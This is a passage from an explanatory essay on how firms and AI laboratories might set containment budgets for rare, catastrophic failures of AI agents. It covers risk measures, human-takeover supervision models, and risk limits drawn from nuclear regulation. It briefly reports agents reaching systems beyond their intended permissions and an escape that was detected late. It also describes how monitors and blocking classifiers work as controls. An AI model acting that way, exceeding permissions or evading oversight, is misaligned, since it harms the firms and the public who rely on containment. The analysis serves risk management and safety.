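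4. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces that to $646 billion.

The benefits exceed the costs by more than 60%, even with a low value of life and a high discount rate. They are more than 20 times the costs with the department's main value of life of $11.8 million, a 3% discount rate and the preferred estimate of a 0.5-point reduction in risk.

Most of the calculation is conventional, but the first step is a judgment. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit present evidence, and suggest that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this "a low bar". If the true figure were below about 1 in 1,600, the package would fail their test.

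Jones's baseline implies that spending $400 billion would reduce the risk of extinction by only about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of the reduction that Shulman and Thornley assume for their package. The two papers cover different dangers and measures, but neither has data on how much each dollar spent reduces risk.

In slides from July 2025, Jones still listed the evidence on effectiveness as an open question. Jones also changed two inputs to a simple calculation from the January paper, lowering the assumed risk from 1% to 0.1% and raising the assumed effect of 1% more spending from a 0.01% cut in the risk to a 0.1% cut. The two changes cancelled out, so the recommended spending was at least 1.8% of GDP in both versions.

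A sceptic could reasonably call such results arbitrary, since an analyst can arrive at almost any budget by choosing the probabilities to suit it. Shulman and Thornley describe the estimates for AI as the most speculative of the three, because human-level AI did not exist when they wrote. Weitzman warned economists not to give policymakers a false impression of precision about extreme events.

Ignoring a catastrophe because its probability is uncertain amounts to setting that probability at zero, which Weitzman considered indefensible. Analysts can also use cost-benefit calculations without first choosing a probability. Shulman and Thornley budget up to $10 billion of their package for AI safety and governance. On their most cautious values, that part would pay for itself if it reduced the decade's risk of a global catastrophe by 1 in 65,000. People who disagree about the size of the risk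 may still agree on whether the spending would reduce it by more than that.

A laboratory can do the same with its containment budget. In the running example, spending $10 million a year is best if about 1 containment failure in 1.5 million would kill everyone in the country. A laboratory that thinks the danger is greater should spend more, as long as it cares about the lives of outsiders and the extra money would still make failures rarer.

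## Replacing the average with measures of extreme loss

The calculations so far minimise an average loss, even when they include the cost of a catastrophe. That is why a 10% yearly chance of losing $20 million and a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $20 billion led to the same budget. A firm can still weigh spending against losses but minimise a different measure, such as the losses in its worst years.

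### Risk aversion

Economists usually describe a cautious decision-maker with a utility function, U, which rises with wealth but more slowly the richer the person or firm is. Losing a second $10 million then hurts more than losing the first. Huang, Hu and Behara (2008), in *An economic analysis of the optimal information security investment*, gave the firm in the Gordon–Loeb model such a function. A firm with wealth W chooses its spending z to maximise

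S(z) × U(W − L − z) + (1 − S(z)) × U(W − z)

In "An economic analysis of the optimal information security investment in the case of a ..." Huang, Hu and Behara found that such a firm should spend nothing on security if the potential loss is below some minimum. Above that minimum, the best budget rises with the potential loss. Gordon and Loeb had expected risk aversion to raise spending, but Huang, Hu and Behara found that a more risk-averse firm does not always spend more.

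The running example shows how both can be right. Suppose every failure costs exactly $20 million and U is exponential, so that U(w) = −exp(−rw), where r measures risk aversion. Maximising utility is then the same as minimising

z + (1/r) × ln(1 + S(z) × (exp(rL) − 1))

At z = 0, this is the most the firm would pay each year to eliminate the risk. All figures are illustrative.

| Risk aversion, r (per $ million) | Most the firm would pay to remove the risk ($ million) | Best budget ($ million) |
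|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 3.2 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 1.13 |
| 0.3 | 12.4 | 2.41 |
| 0.5 | 15.4 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 17.7 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 18.8 | 0 |

As the firm becomes more cautious, its budget rises to about $2.4 million and then falls back to zero. Spending on prevention lowers the chance of a failure but never removes it, and the firm bears the expense whether or not a failure happens. An extremely cautious firm cares almost only about its worst outcome, in which it has paid for containment and lost $20 million anyway, so each dollar it spends on containment makes that outcome a dollar worse.

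Measures that limit the damage don't have this problem. A sandbox that halves the chance of failure and an emergency switch that halves the cost of every failure are each worth $1 million a year to a risk-neutral firm. When r is 0.1, the sandbox is worth $2.2 million and the switch $3.4 million. When r is 1, the sandbox is worth $0.7 million and the switch $10 million. A cautious firm should therefore put more of its money into backups, emergency switches and divided networks, and judge preventive measures separately.

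Most real firms probably belong in the upper half of the table, where caution raises the budget. Choosing r is difficult because a value that looks sensible for one loss can be absurd for another. A firm with r at 0.05 would pay $3.2 million to remove a 10% chance of losing $20 million. With the same r, it would pay $19.8 billion to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $20 billion.

A worse problem is that exponential utility weights large losses so heavily that its average is infinite for every Pareto distribution, even those with a finite average loss. Other risk-averse utility functions can give finite results for some heavy-tailed losses, but Chen and Wang warn that they too can give infinite results when the average loss is infinite. One exception they list is a decision-maker with limited liability, whose utility cannot fall below a fixed level. The result is then finite because it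 leaves out the losses that a bankrupt firm would pass on to others.

Chen and Wang also propose a way to compare two plans that both have an infinite expected cost. The analyst pairs the plans' outcomes by rank (median with median, 99th percentile with 99th percentile) and adds up the differences. This can show that one sandbox is better than another at the same price. The firm in the running example can't use it to set a budget when the tail index is 1 or below, because any larger budget then has an infinite advantage over any smaller one, so by this measure the firm should always spend more.

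### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Banks and insurers more often look at a chosen slice of bad outcomes. Value at risk at the 99% level is the loss that a firm will exceed in no more than one year in a hundred. Wang, Chaudhury and Rao (2008) brought it into security budgeting because averages such as the annualised loss expectancy cannot fully describe rare failures with very high costs. Expected shortfall at the same level is the average loss in the worst 1% of years. It equals the average of value at risk over all the levels beyond 99%:

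ES_p = (1/(1 − p)) × ∫ VaR_u du, with u running from p to 1

The two measures give opposite answers about the pair of dangers with equal expected losses.

| Danger | Expected loss ($ million) | 99% value at risk ($ million) | 99% expected shortfall ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing $20 million | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $20 billion | 2 | 0 | 200 |

The danger that could bankrupt the firm has a 99% value at risk of zero, because it strikes in fewer than one year in a hundred. Its expected shortfall is ten times that of the other danger. But for any danger rarer than 1 in 100, the 99% expected shortfall is 100 times the expected loss, so two such dangers with the same expected loss get the same score, however much their worst losses differ. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $2 billion scores $200 million, the same as the 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $20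 billion.

When losses follow a Pareto distribution with minimum m and tail index a, both measures have simple formulas. If the yearly chance of failure is P and is above 1%, then

VaR = m × (P/0.01)^(1/a)

Losses above any threshold x follow a Pareto distribution too, with the same index and with x as the minimum. Their average is ax/(a − 1), so

ES = VaR × a/(a − 1)

for a above 1. The next table uses the running example's minimum of $5 million and shows what the first $0.5 million of spending achieves by cutting the chance of failure from 10% to 5%.

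| Tail index, a | Value at risk before ($ million) | After | Expected shortfall before ($ million) | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 23 | 15 | 70 | 44 |
| 4/3 | 28 | 17 | 112 | 67 |
| 1.2 | 34 | 19 | 204 | 115 |
| 1.05 | 45 | 23 | 941 | 486 |
| 1 | 50 | 25 | Infinite | Infinite |
| 0.7 | 134 | 50 | Infinite | Infinite |

Expected shortfall has the same weakness as the average it was meant to replace. It is infinite whenever the tail index is 1 or below, however much the firm spends, and it is very sensitive to the index when the index is just above 1. Chen and Wang note that the same is true of all convex risk measures, which many theorists prefer for their other properties.

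Value at risk stays finite in every row only because it does not depend on the size of losses beyond its threshold. Suppose there is a 10% chance of failure, and nine failures in ten cost $5 million while the tenth costs $155 million. The 99% value at risk is $5 million, and it would still be $5 million if the tenth failure cost $155 billion.

A firm can also make value at risk disappear from its project reports by dividing its work into smaller projects. If ten projects each have a 0.9% chance of a $20 million failure, each project's value at risk is zero. Yet the firm has an 8.6% chance of at least one failure, and its overall value at risk is $20 million. A manager who added up the values in the ten project reports would get zero and wrongly conclude that no containment was needed.

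Chen and Wang mention range value at risk as a compromise, which averages the losses between two levels. When a is 0.7, the average between the 99% and 99.9% levels is $585 million before any spending and $217 million after the first $0.5 million is spent. This average is finite and reflects more of the tail, but it leaves out the worst year in a thousand, when a catastrophe would most likely occur.

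To turn any of these measures into a budget, the firm has to decide how much weight to give it. The table shows some possibilities at a = 4/3. In the rows with a 10% charge, the firm keeps a reserve equal to the measure, and tying up that money costs 10% a year.

| What the firm minimises, together with spending | Best budget ($ million) | Remaining chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.5 | 5% |
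| Expected loss + 10% of value at risk | 1.0 | 3.2% |
| Expected loss + 10% of expected shortfall | 2.2 | 1.8% |
| Value at risk | 4.5 | 1% |
| Expected shortfall | 9.5 | 0.5% |

The fourth budget is $4.5 million. At that level, the chance of failure reaches exactly 1% and value at risk drops from $5 million to zero, so there is no reason to spend more. The budget would be the same if every failure cost 100 times as much, so the firm is in effect limiting the probability of failure.

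The last budget is nearly five times the expected loss, because the firm treats every year as if it were one of the worst in a hundred. That might suit a firm that could not survive one such year. Like the original budget, this one depends on the average loss, and it rises to $22.4 million at a tail index of 1.05.

### Putting a ceiling on the loss

No loss is unlimited, so the analyst can make the average finite by setting a maximum loss. The statisticians Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb developed a method for this while studying deaths in wars and pandemics, where the tail index is also below 1 but the number of people alive sets an upper limit. They call the resulting average the shadow mean, because it usually can't be seen in the average of past events.

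Their method stretches the losses before fitting the tail. If m is the minimum loss, H the maximum possible and X the recorded loss, the stretched loss is

Y = m − H × ln((H − X)/(H − m))

If the maximum loss H is $100 billion, the transformation barely changes a loss of $1 billion, but it turns $50 billion into $69 billion and $99 billion into $461 billion. The transformed losses have no upper limit, so an analyst can fit a Pareto distribution to them without contradiction. Converting that distribution back into real dollars gives a finite average. The two scales are almost identical for losses far below the maximum, which explains why the data can look as if their average were infinite.

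Applied to the running example, the method gives these results.

| Maximum possible loss | Average if a = 4/3 ($ million) | Best budget ($ million) | Average if a = 0.7 ($ million) | Best budget ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 17 | 0.41 | 62 | 1.3 |
| $10 billion | 18 | 0.46 | 135 | 2.1 |
| $100 billion | 19 | 0.48 | 280 | 3.2 |
| $1 trillion | 20 | 0.49 | 571 | 4.8 |
| $100 trillion | 20 | 0.50 | 2,307 | 10.2 |

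At a = 4/3, the choice of maximum barely matters, but the firm hardly needs a maximum there because the average is finite without one. At 0.7, the average is finite only if losses have a maximum, and each tenfold increase in that maximum roughly doubles the average. The budget in the last row is therefore eight times the budget in the first.

The average also depends on how the analyst imposes the maximum. Counting every loss above $100 billion as exactly $100 billion gives an average of $314 million at a = 0.7, whereas the shadow mean is $280 million. This difference is small compared with the effect of the choice of H.

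For deaths in a pandemic, the maximum loss H is the size of the population. The maximum is harder to set for an AI agent. It could be the loss of everything the agent can reach with its current permissions, which a firm can list and reduce. But that assumes containment works, and agents in the 2026 incidents reached systems that nobody had meant them to reach. The largest defensible figure, something like a year of world output, gives the result in the last row of the table.

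### Planning for the worst plausible distribution

A firm can also list several distributions it considers plausible and pick the budget with the lowest cost under the worst of them, which is called robust optimisation. Expected shortfall is a version of this approach. It belongs to the class of coherent risk measures, and *Cyber Insurance for Cyber Resilience* (2023) explains that anyone who uses such a measure is deciding under a worst-case distribution. *Mitigating Moral Hazard in Cyber Insurance Using Risk Preference Design* (2022) draws the same link to robust optimisation.

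For the 99% expected shortfall, the set contains every distribution that multiplies no outcome's probability by more than 100. If a failure has a 10% chance of happening and always costs $20 million, the worst distribution in the set makes failure certain, and the average loss becomes $20 million. But multiplying probabilities cannot add outcomes that the original distribution left out, so an expected shortfall calculated from a PERT curve that ends at $100 million can never exceed $100 million.

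The set protects against a wrong assumption about the tail only if it includes different tails. Suppose the firm in the running example believes that the tail index lies between 1.05 and 4/3. The heaviest tail, with an index of 1.05, gives the highest cost at every level of spending. The robust budget is therefore the $1.79 million that suits that index, and the rest of the range has no effect on it.

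Minimax regret is a less extreme rule. The regret of a budget is the extra cost it causes compared with the budget that would have been best had the firm known the true tail. The firm chooses the budget whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the running example, a firm that spends z when the true average loss is L has a regret of

(1 + 2z − √(0.2L))² / (2(1 + 2z))

Balancing the two ends of the range gives a budget of $1.15 million, with a regret of at most $0.25 million a year. Budgeting for the wrong end would cost more, up to the $1.7 million a year calculated earlier. A firm that considered both ends equally likely would budget a similar amount, $1.27 million.

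Both rules depend on where the range ends. In the next table the lightest tail is always 4/3, and only the heaviest changes.

| Lowest tail index in the set | Robust budget ($ million) | Minimax regret budget ($ million) | Largest regret of the minimax budget ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| 1.05 | 1.79 | 1.15 | 0.25 |
| 1.01 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1.001 | 15.3 | 7.9 | 6.5 |
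| 1 | None | None | None |

The firm cannot tell from data whether the index is 1.01 or 1.001, yet the difference more than triples both budgets. If it used statistical intervals to define the set, it could not calculate a budget, because all four 95% intervals that Eling and colleagues estimated for financial cyber losses include values below 1.

Somebody therefore has to choose the boundary, and that choice in effect sets the budget. A firm that chooses its own has a motive to leave out the heaviest tails, since much of the loss in those cases falls on outsiders. A regulator doesn't have that motive, but it has the same data and may be tempted to include every danger when others pay for the precautions. Minimax regret at least discourages including too much, because it counts wasted spending as a cost. It also lets each side see what the other's boundary would cost if it turned out to be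 wrong, which makes the stakes easy to discuss.

### Failures that come in clusters

The measures so far treat the year as a single gamble. Real attacks often come in bursts, for instance after someone discovers a new software flaw. Callegaro and colleagues build this into the Gordon–Loeb model with a Hawkes process, in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. The rate of attacks at time t is

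λ(t) = α + (λ₀ − α) × exp(−ξt) + β × Σ exp(−ξ(t − τᵢ))

where α is the underlying rate, λ₀ the rate at the start, and τᵢ the times of past attacks. Each attack raises the rate by β, and the increase fades at a speed set by ξ. In their main case, α is 27 attacks a year, β is 9 and ξ is 15. An attack's effect then halves in about 17 days, and each attack provokes 0.6 others on average. Counting the attacks those provoke in turn, one spontaneous attack becomes 2.5.

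The firm can change its spending from day to day. Its security level grows with spending and decays by about 20% a year as technology ages. Each unit of protection costs more when the firm spends quickly than when it spends steadily. The best policy is to invest whenever an extra dollar of security is worth more than a dollar, and to invest faster when the difference is larger. Under this policy, the firm spends more after a burst of attacks and less when attacks are infrequent.

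Callegaro and colleagues solved the model numerically for a firm whose average loss per successful attack is $10,000. The best policy cut the expected yearly loss from about $395,000 to $142,000. Adjusting spending in response to attacks raised the net benefit over the best constant rate of spending by up to 15% for a firm with little protection and by 2.6% for a well-protected one.

For a firm that starts without protection, knowing the average frequency of attacks adds far more to the net benefit than knowing that they come in bursts. The best policy brings a net benefit 8% to 11% higher than a policy that assumes a steady 27 attacks a year and so misses the provoked attacks. The net benefit is at most 0.6% higher than under a policy that assumes the correct average of 61 attacks a year but ignores their clustering.

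In Callegaro and colleagues' model, the firm is risk-neutral, so only the average loss affects the best policy, as in the original Gordon–Loeb model. They also assume that attacks in a burst are no more damaging than other attacks, though they acknowledge that real bursts may bring larger losses. When they calculate insurance premiums, they add a margin proportional to the standard deviation of the losses. For a Pareto distribution, the standard deviation is infinite unless the tail index is above 2. The running example has a tail index of 4/3, so its margin would be infinite.

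Clustering can still change a containment budget if the firm has overlooked it. Suppose each containment failure in the running example leads to 0.6 more on average, as the attacks do, and the firm has counted only the first failure in each cluster. Counting them all raises the average cost from $20 million to $50 million and the best budget from $0.5 million to $1.08 million.

Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, apply the same process to errors by AI agents. An agent that makes a false claim about its surroundings may rely on it later, so one error can lead to the next. They tested this on records of coding agents, and the 78 sessions held out for testing contained 52 errors. The observed error timings were about 21% more likely per error under a model that used the history of earlier errors than under one that didn't (90% interval roughly 6% to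 40%). Using this history also improved predictions in a second set of 950 test runs. Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and the error labels are provisional.

In the model, a supervisor runs a project in one of two modes: either a human directs the work with help from AI, which costs more, or an agent works alone. The supervisor chooses how carefully to check the work in human mode and how urgently to switch between modes. Checking makes one error less likely to lead to another. The supervisor's objective is progress minus operating costs, a fee for each handover, and a penalty for instability that grows with the square of each loss.

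Yan and colleagues used reinforcement learning in a simulation to train a policy for this problem. The scores below are all negative because costs outweigh rewards, and higher scores are better.

| Policy | Score when the agent starts in control | Score when the human starts in control |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the history of errors | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Trained without the timing of past errors | −95.0 | −97.2 |
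| Agent always in control | −98.1 | – |
| Human always in control | – | −96.0 |

When the agent started in control, both trained policies did better than leaving it in control throughout. But when the human started in control, the policy without the timing of errors scored worse than leaving the human in control throughout.

The best amount of supervision also changed sharply with the inputs. When the agent started in control, the best policy in the main case gave the human control 46% of the time. That share fell to 0.9% when the tendency of errors to trigger further errors was half as strong, and rose to 74% when it was one and a half times as strong. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 75% to 125% of its main-case value cut the share from 76% to 14%. Neither input is easy to measure, and a firm that misjudged either one could supervise its agents far too little or far too much.

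The model suits routine errors better than escapes. It assumes the supervisor sees each incident when it happens, but OpenAI received its own alert about the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion. The supervisor controls how soon a switch is likely but cannot force one at a given moment, so, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge, the model has no emergency stop. Checking reduces the frequency of incidents but not their size. The penalty also squares each loss, so its average would be infinite if losses had the same tail as in the running example.

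### Choosing security, insurance and reserves together

A firm that can't prevent every loss may insure against some of the rest and keep money aside for what remains. Chong, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Risk Assessment for Capital Management*, choose all three amounts at once. In simplified form, the firm minimises

M + Π + K + ω × (average of (R − K)² in the worst 10% of outcomes)

M is security spending, Π is the insurance premium, K is the reserve and R is the loss that insurance does not cover. The last term, with weight ω, penalises a reserve that is too small or too large in a bad year. If the total budget has no limit, the best reserve is the expected shortfall of the uninsured loss, minus an allowance for the return the firm could have earned on the money.

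Chong and colleagues tried this on an unnamed company, using a commercial database of 103,061 cyber incidents. They had no data on the cost or effectiveness of controls, so they assumed three controls, costing $2 million, $8 million and $1 million, that each cut the losses from one weakness by 80%. Insurance paid everything above $100,000 for each type of loss. The full objective counts each item twice, once by type of loss and once for the company as a whole, so the last column is a score rather than an amount the company would pay.

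| Strategy | Security ($ million) | Premiums ($ million) | Reserves ($ million) | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best overall: one control, full insurance | 2.0 | 4.1 | 0.3 | 13.0 |
| Insurance without new controls | 0 | 6.4 | 0.3 | 13.6 |
| All three controls, no insurance | 11.0 | 0 | 7.2 | 80.7 |
| Reserves only | 0 | 0 | 7.8 | 90.0 |
| Best with $5 million to spend | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 55.8 |

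The best plan costs about $6.4 million in total. With only $5 million, the company has to leave most of its losses uninsured, and the score becomes more than four times as bad. Chong and colleagues see this as a reason to plan the three items together, because a company that cut each one separately could easily drop the wrong one.

Insurance accounts for nearly all of the improvement in these results, and new controls add little. This follows from the favorable assumption that the insurer covers losses without any upper limit and charges only their average cost. Real policies have limits, and many now exclude AI, so a laboratory could not buy the coverage that produces the good results in the first two rows.

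The average cost is also doubtful. Chong and colleagues fitted three distributions to the losses and chose the lognormal because it matched best. The Pareto distributions had tail indices of 0.31 to 0.34, which would make a premium based on the average infinite. Even the lognormal curves imply average losses of about $27 million a year before any new controls, but the premiums for covering almost all of those losses total $6.4 million. The calculation may have cut off the far end of the curves when it converted them into discrete steps, in which case the study's premiums are based on a much thinner tail than the one fitted to the data.

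A reserve requirement can still justify spending more on containment than the expected loss does. Suppose the firm in the running example must hold a reserve equal to its 99% expected shortfall, at a cost of 10% a year. With a tail index of 4/3, it needs $112 million if it spends nothing on containment, and holding that sum costs $11.2 million a year. Spending $2.2 million on containment lowers the reserve to about $32 million. This budget exceeds the entire expected loss of $2 million, but it reduces the cost of holding the reserve by about $8 million a year.

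With an index of 0.7, no reserve is large enough to meet that standard. The firm could instead hold a reserve equal to its value at risk, which is $134 million before any spending. That would be enough in 99 years out of 100. In half of the remaining years, the loss would exceed $361 million.

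## Spending to meet a risk limit

A reserve pays for a loss only after it happens. A firm can instead set a risk limit, which is the highest probability of a specified harm that it will accept, and then buy the cheapest containment that meets it. Because the firm sets the limit before the budget, the required spending does not depend on the average loss.

### A limit in the running example

Suppose the firm accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a containment failure that costs more than $1 billion. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $5 million, the chance that a given failure costs that much is (5/1,000)^a, where a is the tail index. Spending z million dollars leaves a 0.10/(1+2z) chance of a failure, so the firm needs

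0.10/(1+2z) × 0.005^a ≤ 0.0001

All the figures are illustrative.

| Tail index, a | Yearly chance of a loss over $1 billion before spending | Spending needed to meet the limit ($ million) | Best budget by expected loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/3 | 1 in 11,700 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.05 | 1 in 2,600 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1 in 2,000 | 2.0 | None |
| 0.7 | 1 in 410 | 11.8 | None |

The limit can be used to set a budget even in the bottom two rows, where the average loss is infinite, because it doesn't depend on how far losses exceed $1 billion. In the top two rows, it requires less spending than the expected-loss calculation. At 4/3, the firm could meet the limit by spending nothing, but it would be $0.5 million a year worse off on average than with its best budget. The firm should therefore treat the spending needed to meet the limit as a minimum, and spend more whenever another dollar saves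 more than a dollar on average.

The required spending still ranges from zero to $11.8 million, depending on a tail index that nobody knows. But a limit works better than an average under that uncertainty. If the firm assigns even a 1% chance to an index of 0.7, its expected loss is infinite, whereas its probability of losing more than $1 billion is still easy to calculate. If it thinks 4/3, 1.05 and 0.7 are equally likely, that probability is about 1 in 1,030 before any spending, and spending $4.4 million reduces it to the limit. If the index is actually 0.7, however, the probability at that budget is about 1 in 4,000, which is 2.5 times the limit.

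Under a single limit, a loss of $1.1 billion counts the same as a loss of $1 trillion. The firm could add a stricter limit, such as at most a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of losing more than $100 billion. At an index of 0.7, this would raise the required spending to $48 million. If the firm kept adding limits that required each tenfold larger loss to be ten times rarer, no budget would satisfy all of them at an index below 1, and the analyst would again have to choose a maximum loss.

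### Nuclear targets and gross disproportion

Nuclear regulators have worked with limits like these for decades. Under the safety goals the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of prompt accidental death that people living near a plant already face. The commission's staff also use a working target for serious core damage of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. Britain's nuclear regulator is stricter about the worst accidents. For those that would kill 100 or more people, its upper level is 1 in 100,000 per year for a site, and its objective is 1 in 10 million.

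Engineers cannot wait for accidents to find out whether a reactor meets such a target, so they estimate its accident rate. They trace the chains of events that could cause an accident (a pump fails, then the backup generator does not start), take the failure rate of each part from its records, and combine the rates. These estimates can be too low. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and at least five had suffered severe core damage, or about 1 per 3,000 reactor-years. That is over three times the American target, although the target did not apply to most of those reactors.

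A laboratory has no comparable records for the parts of its containment. Directly confirming that the yearly risk of a catastrophic loss is no more than 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without such a loss.

British law also requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed underground, the Court of Appeal interpreted this to mean that an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. This test can require more spending than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which lets the employer stop when an extra pound of spending reduces losses by only a pound.

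In the 1980s, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, gave a public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor rough figures for what counted as "gross". Costs could reach three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice the benefits for low risks to the public, and ten times for high ones. At a tail index of 4/3, the firm in the running example would raise its budget from $0.5 million to $1.2 million with a factor of three, and to $2.7 million with a factor of ten. But the rule multiplies the expected loss, so it can't be used to set a budget when that loss is infinite.

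HSE therefore regards a risk above a fixed limit as intolerable in all but exceptional circumstances, and applies the test of gross disproportion to risks below the limit. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it proposed that the risk of an industrial accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if the estimated chance exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year.

The disproportion factor can also show whether a limit is too strict. Suppose the index is 0.7 and no failure can do more than $100 billion of harm, so that the average harm is finite. The best budget for society was then $3.5 million. Meeting the limit requires $11.8 million, and the last dollar prevents about ten cents of expected harm, so the factor is about ten, the top of HSE's range. Meeting a limit ten times stricter would cost $122 million, and the last dollar would prevent about a tenth of a cent of expected harm, which hardly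 anyone would call proportionate.

A firm with $1 billion in assets would not choose to spend enough to meet even the looser limit, since the best budget for the firm itself was $1.4 million. Someone outside the firm has to impose the limit and consider the whole industry when doing so. If 100 firms each just met the limit and their risks were independent, the chance that at least one of them caused a loss above $1 billion would be about 1% a year.

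### Applying limits to AI agents

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, develop a formal version of this approach for AI agents. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. They start from the formula banks use for the expected loss on a loan, which multiplies the probability of default, the share of the money lost in a default, and the amount owed. Their version for an agent is

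expected harm = probability of harmful action × severity × reach

The probability grows with the number of steps an agent takes before anyone checks its work. If each step has a chance h of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful action in T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. With h at 0.4%, it is 4.7% for 12 steps and 9.2% for 24. (Nagaraj and Lee describe this growth as faster than proportional, but by their formula it is slightly slower.)

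Severity is the size of the harm multiplied by the chance that nobody undoes it. Undoing it requires someone to detect the problem in time and then repair it. Reach, or "blast radius", is how much the action can affect. It should include permissions the agent doesn't normally use, because an attacker may find a way to use them.

Multiplying the averages of the three factors will understate the harm, because a single attack can make all three worse at once. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 sessions with invented parameters, and attackers interfered with 3% of the sessions. The average loss was $1,775 per session, but multiplying the averages gave $838. Attackers had interfered with 98% of the worst 1% of sessions.

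Banks hold capital against losses that exceed the expected amount. Nagaraj and Lee give three reasons why no reserve can do the same job for agents:

- Capital and loan losses are both in dollars, while an agent may leak records, misdirect payments and break regulations, and there is no agreed exchange rate between these harms.
- A dollar of capital offsets a dollar of loss from any source, but a firm can't use spare reviewers as backups.
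- Money can make good a loss of money, but it cannot make leaked data secret again.

The point about exchange rates is the weakest, because courts and insurers routinely put prices on leaked records. The point about irreversible harm is much stronger, because a reserve can compensate victims but does not change the probability of the harm, so it cannot help a firm meet a risk limit.

In place of a capital requirement, Nagaraj and Lee have the firm set ceilings. Each type of harm gets a ceiling on its expected shortfall, and irreversible catastrophe gets a maximum probability as well. The firm can buy review (c₁), measures that reverse or confine damage (c₂), and prevention (c₃), at unit costs κ₁, κ₂ and κ₃. It chooses them to minimise

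κ₁c₁ + κ₂c₂ + κ₃c₃

while staying under every ceiling, even against the worst attacker on a list of plausible ones. That is the method of the running example, with several harms and several kinds of control.

The firm also has to state the period its limit covers. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a seemingly strict limit of 1 in 1,000 per session would allow 1,000 irreversible catastrophes a year if the firm ran a million sessions. In their first simulation, review alone could not reduce that yearly number below about 660.

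### Why prevention has no substitute

Their main theorem for a single agent concerns a firm that buys no prevention. Let θ be the smallest loss that an irreversible event can cause and p its probability under the worst attacker on the list. However much the firm spends on review and reversal, its expected shortfall at level τ is at least

θ × p/(1 − τ)

or θ itself if p is larger than 1 − τ. The proof has three steps:

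1. Review and reversal can shrink the recoverable losses towards zero, but the irreversible loss stays as it was. The total can therefore never fall below the irreversible part.
2. Each irreversible event costs at least θ.
3. An event with probability p takes up a share p/(1 − τ) of the worst outcomes, so it adds at least θ times that share to their average.

Suppose that in the running example 1 failure in 100 is irreversible and costs at least $1 billion. Before any spending, the yearly chance of such an event is 1 in 1,000. Years with such an event make up a tenth of the worst 1% of years, so the 99% expected shortfall is at least $100 million. If the firm has set a ceiling of $50 million on this shortfall, it can work out before testing any controls that it has to prevent at least half of the irreversible events. It can stop comparing review tools and backup systems, because none of them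 will be enough.

In Nagaraj and Lee's own example, the lower bound is about $29,700 per session and the ceiling is $2,500. The cheapest plan that meets all the ceilings sets prevention at 99%, although a unit of prevention costs about four times as much as a unit of review. The limit on the probability of catastrophe would have required only 90%. (Their equations make every catastrophe smaller instead of making some of them impossible. If prevention removed a share of the catastrophes, as their text describes it, the probability limit would require about 83%.)

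The theorem depends on one assumption, that review cannot stop an irreversible action. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the conclusion follows almost by definition from this assumption. If reviewers could block a share q of irreversible actions, the bound would shrink by that share, and review could partly replace prevention. Nagaraj and Lee describe the result as a claim about how a particular system is built, which the system's owner has to defend case by case.

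Their first simulation assumes the opposite, since its reviewers block 90% of the harmful actions they examine, including catastrophic ones. Even at that rate, prevention would still be needed in the later example. The simulated expected shortfall from catastrophes alone was about $148,000, so reviewers would have to block more than 98% of them to reduce it to $2,500.

In practice, a check counts as prevention if the action waits for it. A person who approves each payment before it leaves can stop an irreversible transfer, while a monitor that reads the logs an hour later cannot. Anthropic's classifier that blocks a flagged action before it runs is therefore prevention. The classifier can miss things, and so can a misconfigured sandbox, so a firm that buys prevention still needs to estimate how often it fails.

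Nagaraj and Lee also acknowledge that they invented all the parameters and that their simulations cannot measure probabilities much below 1 in 100,000. They consider estimating the real values the main unsolved problem, because a competent attacker tries to make past frequencies unreliable for predicting future attacks.

The simulated catastrophes follow a lognormal distribution. If they instead had a Pareto tail with an index of 1 or below, expected shortfall would exceed its ceiling under any containment that left some chance of failure. A firm could then use only the limit on probability, which was redundant in the example.

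### What developers have committed to

OpenAI and Anthropic rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which stricter safeguards apply. These thresholds do trigger spending. For example, after OpenAI determined on August 7, 2026, that its model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, not only during training and tests. But capability thresholds don't specify how rare a disaster must become before a company can stop adding safeguards. When to add them can also be disputed, as METR's doubts about Anthropic's July models showed.

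One document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, comes close to setting a risk limit. It explains how the company follows new laws such as the European Union's AI Act. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, it defines systemic risk by events that could kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. HSE proposed a maximum of 1 in 5,000 a year for nearly the same harm. The 2025 version of OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework sets a much higher bar of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a maximum probability for such events, or a containment budget based on one.

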